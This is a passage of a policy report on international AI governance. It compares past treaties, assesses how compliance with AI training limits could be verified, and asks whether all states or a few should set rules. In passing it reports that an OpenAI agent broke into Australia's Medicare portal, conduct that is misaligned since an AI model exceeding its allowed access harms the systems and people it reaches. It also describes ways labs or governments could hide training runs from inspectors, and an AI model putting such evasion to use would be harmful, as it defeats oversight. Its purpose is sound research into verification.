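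DuPont was still reluctant to give up CFCs. In 1987 its representatives told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the US environmental regulator wanted ten. DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only in March 1988, days after an international panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere.

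#### What the treaty required

Forty-six countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty froze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, and required cuts of 20% by 1993 and 50% by 1998. Many scientists and environmental groups thought it too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In 1990, members agreed to end production of those CFCs by 2000.

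The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after its adoption. It needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so small consumers couldn't have brought it into force without the large ones. The US Senate approved it unanimously.

A country that refused to join the Montreal Protocol would lose suppliers and customers in member countries. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, unless the non-member was following the rules anyway. Import bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow.

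Despite the threat, China and India stayed out at first, partly because they wanted help paying for the new technology. Developing countries with low consumption already had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund for them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since joined.

#### Counting factories instead of spray cans

The Montreal Protocol has no inspection body. Governments report what their companies produce, import and export. McDonald explains that less than 2% of the ozone-depleting gases escaped during production, but the users who released the rest were too scattered to monitor. The negotiators therefore regulated trade and the few producers, which were much easier to count.

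The chemical industry was already tracking its fluorocarbon production and sales before the Montreal Protocol. An accounting firm compiled companies' figures for the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), which the association gave to the UN's environment programme five years before the treaty.

Scientists can also check the totals governments report by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although governments had declared almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. An AI treaty could not rely on this method, because air sampling cannot detect an unreported training run.

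#### Who set the pace

Once the treaty was in place, the companies strongly influenced how fast it tightened. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves. Thirteen producers pooled their safety testing, and DuPont alone committed more than $45 million to research on substitutes in 1989. Diplomats relied on these firms to tell them which cuts were feasible.

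The firms disagreed about what should replace CFCs. DuPont expanded production of substitutes that still did some damage to ozone, while its British rival ICI moved faster to ones that did none. American and European governments then differed over how soon to ban the damaging substitutes, which Falkner attributes to their companies' product plans. Governments negotiating about AI could similarly end up defending whichever safety rules suit their own countries' labs.

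The most important difference from AI is that DuPont could replace the product it gave up with one that did the same job and sold at a higher price, while a lab that agrees not to train a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell instead. Some labs might still gain from strict safety standards that their rivals would find harder to meet, so the industry could split as the chemical industry did. That split would help with a rule on testing or security much more than with a limit on training.

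### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Unlike the ozone negotiators, its negotiators had to account for the many ordinary chemicals that can also go into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Checking compliance therefore required inspections of private factories.

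There were thousands of such factories, so the industry was far less concentrated than CFC production. But its companies didn't sell chemical weapons and had little interest in being associated with them. The treaty would require paperwork and inspections, but the companies could keep nearly all their products.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had collected the CFC figures, decided to help design the inspections. Companies in several countries let officials run trial inspections to see whether inspectors could do their job without learning trade secrets. For the most intrusive inspections, the treaty allows "managed access", under which a site can cover equipment or close files if it offers inspectors another way to check that nothing illegal is going on.

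The association also wanted the United States to join because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The association warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

The system works through governments. A British company sends its declaration to a national authority, which passes it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*. The OPCW then chooses plants to visit. It carried out its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015), an average of about 160 a year. By 2023, its inspectors had also verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of weapons that members had declared, reports Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and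 Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*.

The stockpiles that countries declare may not include all their chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over a stockpile. The OPCW (2026) says it has obtained more evidence that the former government withheld information about the extent of its programme. Between November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams visited eight suspected locations that Syria had never declared. They could do so because a new government had taken power and was cooperating.

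For such cases, the treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member has ever done so, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might provoke one in return. Although American support made the treaty much stronger, the United States also weakened these inspections at home. Its law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

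### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add declarations, visits to relevant laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected breaches to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger the country's biodefence work and companies' confidential information. Most other governments were willing to continue, but they worked by consensus and didn't want to go ahead without the Americans. The talks collapsed by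 the end of the year, and nobody has revived the draft.

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits, and they had some reason to fear theft. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, which a visitor could steal with a swab. Visits are less of a threat to a chemical company, whose value lies more in a factory that makes products by the tonne.

The same biology makes cheating easy, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, in the fermenters used to make vaccines, and sterilise everything before an inspector arrives. American officials therefore had a serious argument that inspections would expose honest companies more than governments that cheated. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would at least make a large secret programme riskier and more expensive to hide.

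Industry secrecy was only one reason the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. The Pentagon had its own secrets to protect, and some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments opposed. The Bush administration might well have rejected the draft even without the pharmaceutical lobby.

A frontier lab is more like the drug company than the chemical plant in this respect, because its model's parameters are also small enough to steal. The lab could therefore make the same objection to foreign inspectors.

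### Is the path of 1953 open for AI?

In his PassBlue essay, Gabriel Accascina thinks AI governance could still follow the path that led to the IAEA's founding between 1953 and 1957. He thinks the United States and the Soviet Union created the agency because both eventually preferred "mutual visibility" to "mutual opacity".

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the idea without a promise never to use nuclear weapons, so the United States began drafting the agency's statute with friendly governments. The Soviet Union joined the talks in 1955. Eighty-one countries approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

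The United States and the Soviet Union set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to spread civilian nuclear technology and to make sure that the countries receiving it didn't build weapons. Neither opened its own bomb factories to the agency. Even today, the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect labs everywhere except in the United States and China.

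The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had very little power at first. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Inspectors gained the right to check all of a country's nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only in treaty members without nuclear weapons. In 1991 the agency discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear programme alongside the sites under inspection, and began seeking wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

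#### Counting kilograms

The inspections, known as safeguards, work like bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 20 and sends out 30, it should have 90 left. Inspectors weigh and test the material, seal containers and install cameras to record activity between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy would be alarming.

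No comparable number exists for a frontier model. Compute is the most obvious thing to count, but a given quantity of it doesn't produce a known amount of danger.

Governments also owned most of what the inspectors wanted to count. The United States let private companies run nuclear reactors from 1954 but kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, considers an agency like the IAEA much less appropriate for AI, because private companies lead the work and its main ingredients are digital and easier to obtain. That last point applies less to the most advanced systems, which depend on scarce chips. His stronger objection is that the nuclear powers agreed on what they wanted to prevent, while governments still dispute how serious the long-term dangers of AI are.

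Countries accepted safeguards partly to get reactors and fuel, and those that cheat can lose both. The IAEA can also report them to the Security Council. North Korea was willing to accept these consequences. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has been under UN sanctions ever since.

Accascina is right that a great power's refusal need not last, since the Soviet Union reversed its position in less than two years. His first step, a small unit with voluntary access to the labs, is about as modest as the IAEA was in 1957. But an American president launched the IAEA, and the current president has rejected global control of AI. The IAEA's founders also didn't attempt the harder part of Accascina's plan, regular inspection inside the leading powers.

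### How the United States left the minimum tax

The global minimum tax is a set of common rules that countries write into their own laws, so it isn't strictly a treaty. But it is the most recent large attempt to make private companies follow an international rule, and its designers tried to make it work even if a company's home state refused to take part.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earn them. By August 2026 more than 60 had put the rules into law, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, it owes another $10 million, and three rules decide who collects it:

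1. The country where the company earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home state can collect it.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it between them.

Under the third rule, a home state that stayed outside would gain nothing for its companies, because other governments would collect the money. The scheme therefore had a built-in penalty for non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did.

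The Biden administration supported the deal, but Congress never adopted the rules. President Trump declared on his first day back in office that the deal had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then proposed "section 899", which would have imposed extra taxes on residents of countries whose taxes discriminated against American companies, as Simmons & Simmons' *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US* (2025) explains.

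The threat worked within weeks. On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) accepted that groups with American parent companies should be fully exempt from the second and third rules, on their domestic and foreign profits. Its statement described the removal of section 899 as "crucial" to the understanding. In January 2026 the wider group of more than 145 countries agreed. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* called this a "historic victory" for American sovereignty. The exemption is written in general terms, but EY (2026) notes that only the United States qualifies.

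The exemption leaves other governments' domestic top-up taxes in place, as Vella and Jha point out in *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*, so an American company with profits in Ireland can still owe the Irish top-up. Governments also plan to review whether the arrangement gives American groups an unfair advantage. That review is expected to finish by 2029, according to MHA's *Pillar Two*. Until now each country has assessed its own tax laws, but governments are starting to check each other's, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026).

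This is a discouraging precedent for governing American AI labs from abroad. Dozens of governments had a rule in force, with a penalty designed for this situation, but they gave up the parts that reached American companies' worldwide profits rather than face retaliation. They kept the part that applied to business within their own borders. The EU's rules on AI models sold in Europe resemble the part they kept, whereas a foreign rule on how OpenAI trains its models in the United States would resemble the parts they gave up.

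The official justification for the exemption was that American companies already face minimum taxes at home. This is somewhat more encouraging, because a government that wanted the same treatment for its AI labs would presumably have to show that it regulates them. Congress has not yet passed much regulation that the United States could cite.

### What the successes share

| Agreement | Producers | Substitute | Leading home state | How others check | Cost of breaking it or staying out |
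|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A few chemical firms | Yes, at a higher price | United States in favour | Production reports, air measurements | Loss of trade |
| Chemical weapons | Thousands of private plants | Not needed | United States in favour | Declarations and inspections | Some loss of trade, possible sanctions |
| Biological weapons | Many firms and state laboratories | Not needed | United States for the ban, against the protocol | No inspections | No set penalty |
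| IAEA safeguards | Mostly governments | Civilian nuclear power | United States and Soviet Union in favour | Measurement of material | Loss of nuclear supplies, possible sanctions |
| Minimum tax | Thousands of multinationals | Not applicable | United States in favour, then against | Tax returns, review of national laws | Other countries collect the tax, but no longer from exempt American groups |

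Private companies made CFCs and industrial chemicals, and governments still regulated both by treaty, so private production doesn't by itself prevent an effective agreement. In both cases, the companies made the rules easier to carry out once they had decided that a treaty was coming and that they could accept it.

The number of producers seems to matter less than people often assume. Chemical weapons inspectors had thousands of plants to cover and managed reasonably well. The few frontier AI labs should be easier to monitor, but their small number won't help much if their home states object.

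The three more successful arrangements had the support of the leading home state, covered something outsiders could count or inspect, and penalized countries that stayed out. The biological weapons protocol lost American support and would have required checking something very hard to see. The minimum tax also penalized outsiders, but when the United States, the most powerful of them, changed its mind, it was able to remove the penalty by threatening a larger one. Home-state support therefore looks like the most important of the three conditions.

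The cases also suggest that companies accept some kinds of rules more readily than others. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would resemble the chemical weapons treaty, because the labs don't want to sell that service and could keep their other products. A limit on training would require them to give up what they are trying to build.

Five cases can't prove any of this. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a government is more willing to support a treaty when its companies can adapt and when it can catch cheats, so it's hard to tell which condition affected the outcome. The sample is also far from random. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, and the table leaves out treaties that governments never tried to negotiate, such as one on social media.

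The most useful cases are treaties that made private companies stop selling a major product, and the sample has only one, the Montreal Protocol. By 1986, DuPont was earning little from the product in question and expected to earn more from another.

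## Could anyone check that a lab was complying?

If a lab cooperates, outsiders can already check whether it tests its models before release. Nobody could yet reliably enforce a limit on training against a lab or government determined to cheat. Releases are public, but training happens inside data centres, and nobody can tell from outside the building what the chips are doing.

### What an inspector would need to see

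A duty to test before release is fairly easy to check, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. An inspector has to establish that somebody ran the tests properly, and on the same model that customers got. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing is still young, so the inspector might confirm that a lab had done its tests without learning whether the model was safe.

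Incident reports are harder to check, since nobody can prove that a lab had no unreported incidents. But victims may notice a break-in, employees may disclose it, and the lab's records of its agents' actions may contain evidence of it. OpenAI took weeks to record the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, so an inspector would also need to check that the lab monitors its agents, which requires access to records more than new technology.

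Testers can easily check part of a ban on a specific use, such as designing biological weapons, by seeing whether a lab's model refuses such requests. But to show that nobody uses any model this way, inspectors would have to monitor every copy. That might be possible for a model that never leaves the lab's own servers, but not for an open-weight model on a home computer.

A cap on training compute requires the most checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks: whether the lab's account of its computing is true, whether the work it describes is within the rules, whether its known data centres have done any other large jobs, and whether there are any hidden data centres. All four have to be reliable, because a lab could cheat by getting past only the weakest one.

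### Hiding 10^26 operations

California's frontier law starts at 10^26 operations, which makes a useful example. Assume again that H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With 100,000 chips, the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days. The table adds estimates of power use and cooling equipment from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), with the power figure scaled up for the largest site.

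| H100 chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 290 days | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 8 years | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 80 years | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

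Only the two larger sites could finish training the model before it was obsolete, and both are easy to notice. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists other signs that governments can look for without the suspect's permission, including electricity use, customs records and large payments, and the chips for the largest site would cost billions of dollars.

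A government that worked hard to hide its chips might still succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The satellite test was a single small study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Hiding a training run inside a known data centre is much easier than hiding the data centre itself. A company with 100,000 chips can claim that it is using them to answer customers' questions, and satellite images can't show whether that is true.

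### Why a fixed threshold wears out

If engineers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, 10,000 chips could do the job in 29 days, and 1,000 chips could do it in under ten months in a building with cooling equipment like a supermarket's. Governments could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, but they would then have far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Faster chips also make checking harder, because the same work fits into a smaller building.

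Stopping the research behind better algorithms would be harder still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, and inspectors have a better chance of noticing these larger experiments.

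A lab could also spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a large model together, so a rule that exempted smaller data centres could miss such a run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres.

Labs also do a lot of computing after the initial training, when a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A cap that counted only the initial run would miss this work, and another company could do it later on a published model. One draft treaty therefore sets separate limits of 10^24 operations for training and 10^23 for what comes afterwards. Other proposals would allow up to 10^27 operations in total, a thousand times the draft treaty's training limit, so supporters of a cap disagree widely about where to set it.

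Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could maintain any fixed limit indefinitely. They think checks should focus on the most advanced models, to give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

### Finding the chips

A cap would need a register of who owns which chips, and no government or international body has a complete one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each. New chips are easier to register because so few factories make them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registries as feasible in the near term.

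A register also has to stay accurate after the chips are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres from the server.

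Researchers have built a rough prototype of a location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for Nvidia. The method doesn't work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse, and a capable adversary may be able to distort the timing. Congress may make some form of location check compulsory, since the Senate's defence bill included a version of the Chip Security Act, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

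Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and telling their owners to send them to the nearest American embassy within a day or two. Data centres already replace broken chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so this would be only a small nuisance. No one has tried it yet, and an embassy would need secure storage and somebody who can recognise a fake chip.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments allowed it. They would count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras. They would also need to switch machines on to check that they are real, because American prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled one inspection with dummy servers that carried copied labels. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake.

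### Finding out what the chips did

Inspectors could count every chip and still not know whether the chips had trained a forbidden model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips keep records. At random moments, a chip would save a short code calculated from the part of the model in its memory. The code wouldn't reveal the model, but only that version of the model would produce it. The lab would keep a full record of each training run, including data and settings. An inspector who found a code could ask the lab which run it came from and have parts of that run repeated to check the answer.

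Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run uses a share *q* of the world's chips, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A run on 100,000 of 20 million chips uses 0.5% of them, so about 460 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one chip from the run, provided all the chips had kept usable records. Using 10,000 chips for ten times as long would barely reduce the chance of detection, because inspectors who checked 460 chips a month would have ten months to find one.

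Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021, so staffing isn't the main obstacle. Chips don't currently keep the records inspectors would need, and many older ones lack the security features to do so. Inspectors would also need a way to tell training apart from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

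Other designs would monitor the chips from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster, as evidence to compare with the work a lab has declared. It wouldn't reveal undeclared chips. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that repeats declared work on one rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot is far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

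A cruder method might be ready sooner. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups. The data centre could still serve customers but couldn't train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code.

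Daniel Kokotajlo proposed to the Senate a limit on the share of compute that labs spend on AI research. Checking compliance with a rule like this requires knowing what the compute was used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log each job with its purpose and publish the totals. They admit that labs looking for loopholes could get around the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. That figure comes from analysis on paper, not a trial at a lab.

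### People on the inside

An outside evaluator who works in the lab can ask staff why they ran a job, which no device can do. Scher cites as a precedent the US nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something similar, but the best-documented visit so far is the six days METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI.

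How useful evaluators are depends on their terms of access. If the lab pays them, chooses what they see and approves what they publish, evaluators have good reasons to soften their criticism. The auditors promised under the White House accord have no common testing standards, but a regulator could write those standards and give auditors the right to enter labs.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues count them among the methods closest to being ready. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues mention three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money and received $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. California's frontier AI law already bars labs from retaliating against some employees who report catastrophic risks, but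 it doesn't pay them.

A secret government project would be harder to expose this way, because the government could employ fewer people, choose them for loyalty and cut off their contact with outsiders. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could also insist on regular private interviews, so that employees wouldn't have to risk making contact themselves.

### Who could do the checking?

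The expertise exists but is spread across organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and its American counterpart, CAISI, know how to test models, but neither has the job of counting chips or monitoring training runs. Unlike them, the EU's AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models sold in Europe.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control office, knows more about where chips go. But Avellar and Grunewald say it has a small budget and outdated technology, and they don't expect the $450 million requested for 2027 to solve the problem. They propose giving much of the work to private auditors accredited by the bureau, a system that doesn't exist yet.

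The UN has no laboratory for testing frontier models, no list of who owns AI chips, no right to enter data centres and no intelligence service. National institutes could lend it experts, but only a treaty or a Security Council decision could give those experts the right to enter.

The United States and China might prefer to check each other directly, without the UN. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow did this with their nuclear forces, while the IAEA handles agreements among many states. Direct checks would keep sensitive findings between the two governments, but everyone else would have to trust their account of the results.

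### Inspecting without learning secrets

Labs will resist giving foreign inspectors free access to their computers because they fear theft. "Confidential computing", a security feature of some recent chips, may let inspectors test a model without that access. The lab supplies the model, the inspector supplies the tests, and both sides read the program that will run the tests before it starts. The chip then runs the program without showing either side the other's material, and releases only a result, such as pass or fail.

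Britain's institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, especially a government that has physical possession of the chips. The Chinese government would also have to trust security features that Nvidia designed into its chips, and the US government might have to trust Huawei's.

One proposal is a small, separate computing cluster that both sides vet and guard, and that lets a lot of information in but very little out. A related proposal, in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, would extend confidential computing to a whole data centre and add security cameras that outsiders could check. A lab could then prove facts about a model's general design without handing over its parameters.

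The location of a data centre is less sensitive than what is in it. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so declaring where data centres are should also be possible.

Military computing is the hardest case to check. Exempting it from an agreement would let a government move forbidden training to an army data centre, but few generals will want foreign inspectors inside one. A compromise might let inspectors count the chips and check the connections between them without learning what the army uses them for.

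### Is partial detection enough?

Much of this has been proposed but not built. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research before they could be used. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools still weren't ready. He thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

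The AI researcher David Krueger went further, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world should stop making the chips because technical verification is more complicated and less robust (openparliament.ca). A halt would be easier to check because so few factories make the chips, but it would also stop the supply for harmless uses.

A stronger argument from sceptics is that while one hidden missile barely changes the balance between two nuclear powers, one hidden superintelligence might change it completely. A country that complied with an agreement could then be worse off than if it had never signed it.

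Supporters of verification reply that a lab that cheats doesn't know which check will catch it. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. Real methods are less independent, because a well-run secret project may defeat several at once. Still, Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes cheating more expensive. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

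Deterrence should work better on companies than on governments. A lab's executives can go to prison, its engineers can find other jobs, and its investors can take their money out. The leaders of a secret state programme have much less to fear from a small chance of discovery, unless other governments have agreed on a serious response.

Inspectors also have to find the violation in time. On 100,000 chips, the run in the example would finish in 29 days, and a monthly inspection might discover it only after somebody had copied the finished model. Shavit suggests investigating runs well before they reach the legal limit and inspecting chips on a rolling basis. Inspectors would then catch more violations before the runs finished, but they would also investigate more labs that had done nothing wrong.

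## Should the rules be made by all states or by a few?

Inspectors can enter a frontier lab only if its home state lets them, so a serious agreement needs the United States and China. People disagree about whether it also needs every other country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants all countries to help write the rules. The Trump administration rejects global rules, though it makes agreements with small groups of countries. Others would start with narrow rules among the states that matter most and let the rest join later.

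### The case for including everyone

Guterres urged leaders to regulate AI in his last address to the General Assembly, in September (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). In the Security Council on 24 November, he called for countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). He also called for an eventual multilateral framework for managing those risks, under independent oversight.

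His first reason is that everyone bears the risk. Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. One of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal, although Australia has no leading frontier lab and had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them live abroad. Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was promoting American products, but his figures also mean that most users can't vote for the government that oversees the labs.

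The second reason is that countries with labs will write rules that suit themselves. In Shanghai in July, Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that he added in November that developing countries have had little influence over technologies that will shape their economies. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, likewise compares AI with tax and debt rules that others designed. Such rules can hurt other countries even when their writers intend no harm. The Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule had a genuine security purpose, but it would have limited how many chips Poland could buy.

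Guterres also warned in September that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If only some countries restrict risky work, companies can move it to the others. This is a bigger problem for work that needs little hardware, such as running a published model, than for a frontier training run.

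Finally, supporters expect governments to obey rules more readily if they helped to write them.

None of this requires a world regulator. When the United States raised the same objection in 2025, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, denied that the UN was attempting a "top-down" power grab. He said sovereign governments would keep control of regulation while the UN provided platforms for cooperation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. But the American suspicion has some basis, because the independent oversight Guterres now wants goes further than a platform.

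A forum of all states might also spend little time on the labs. Groups and governments sent more than 1,500 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. Most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Guterres has responded by promoting a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund could do a lot of good, but it might not change what companies such as OpenAI do.

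### The American objection

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and "won't allow that to happen". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" need careful management, according to *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026). He was a little more cautious than in September, when he dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as "a HOAX".

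Kratsios made the argument most fully in New Delhi in February, seven months before he questioned the Security Council's expertise. He said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes it easier to use AI for tyranny. He added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination.

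Local rules make sense for AI in schools or hospitals, where countries want different things, but less sense for an agent that breaks into computers in another country, because the country that suffers the damage can't regulate the test that caused it. Kratsios is also right that most of the UN's AI work so far has been symbolic. But governments often give up a little freedom because others do the same, as they do with common airline safety standards.

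His worry about tyranny has some support. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean information security and content control. If those regulators helped write a global standard for safe AI, it could require models to avoid politically sensitive subjects. People who want some rules for AI should object to that, as should Americans who want none.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, supports the point about established companies even though he wants more regulation. He writes in an essay for Just Security that big companies call for regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. National rules could have the same effect, though.

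Kratsios also warned that fear could leave AI's promise unrealised, as he thinks it did with nuclear power. This is a weaker argument against a global body, because high construction costs, accidents and domestic opposition held back nuclear power much more than the IAEA did. Governments created the IAEA partly to promote nuclear power.

#### Small groups that Washington chooses

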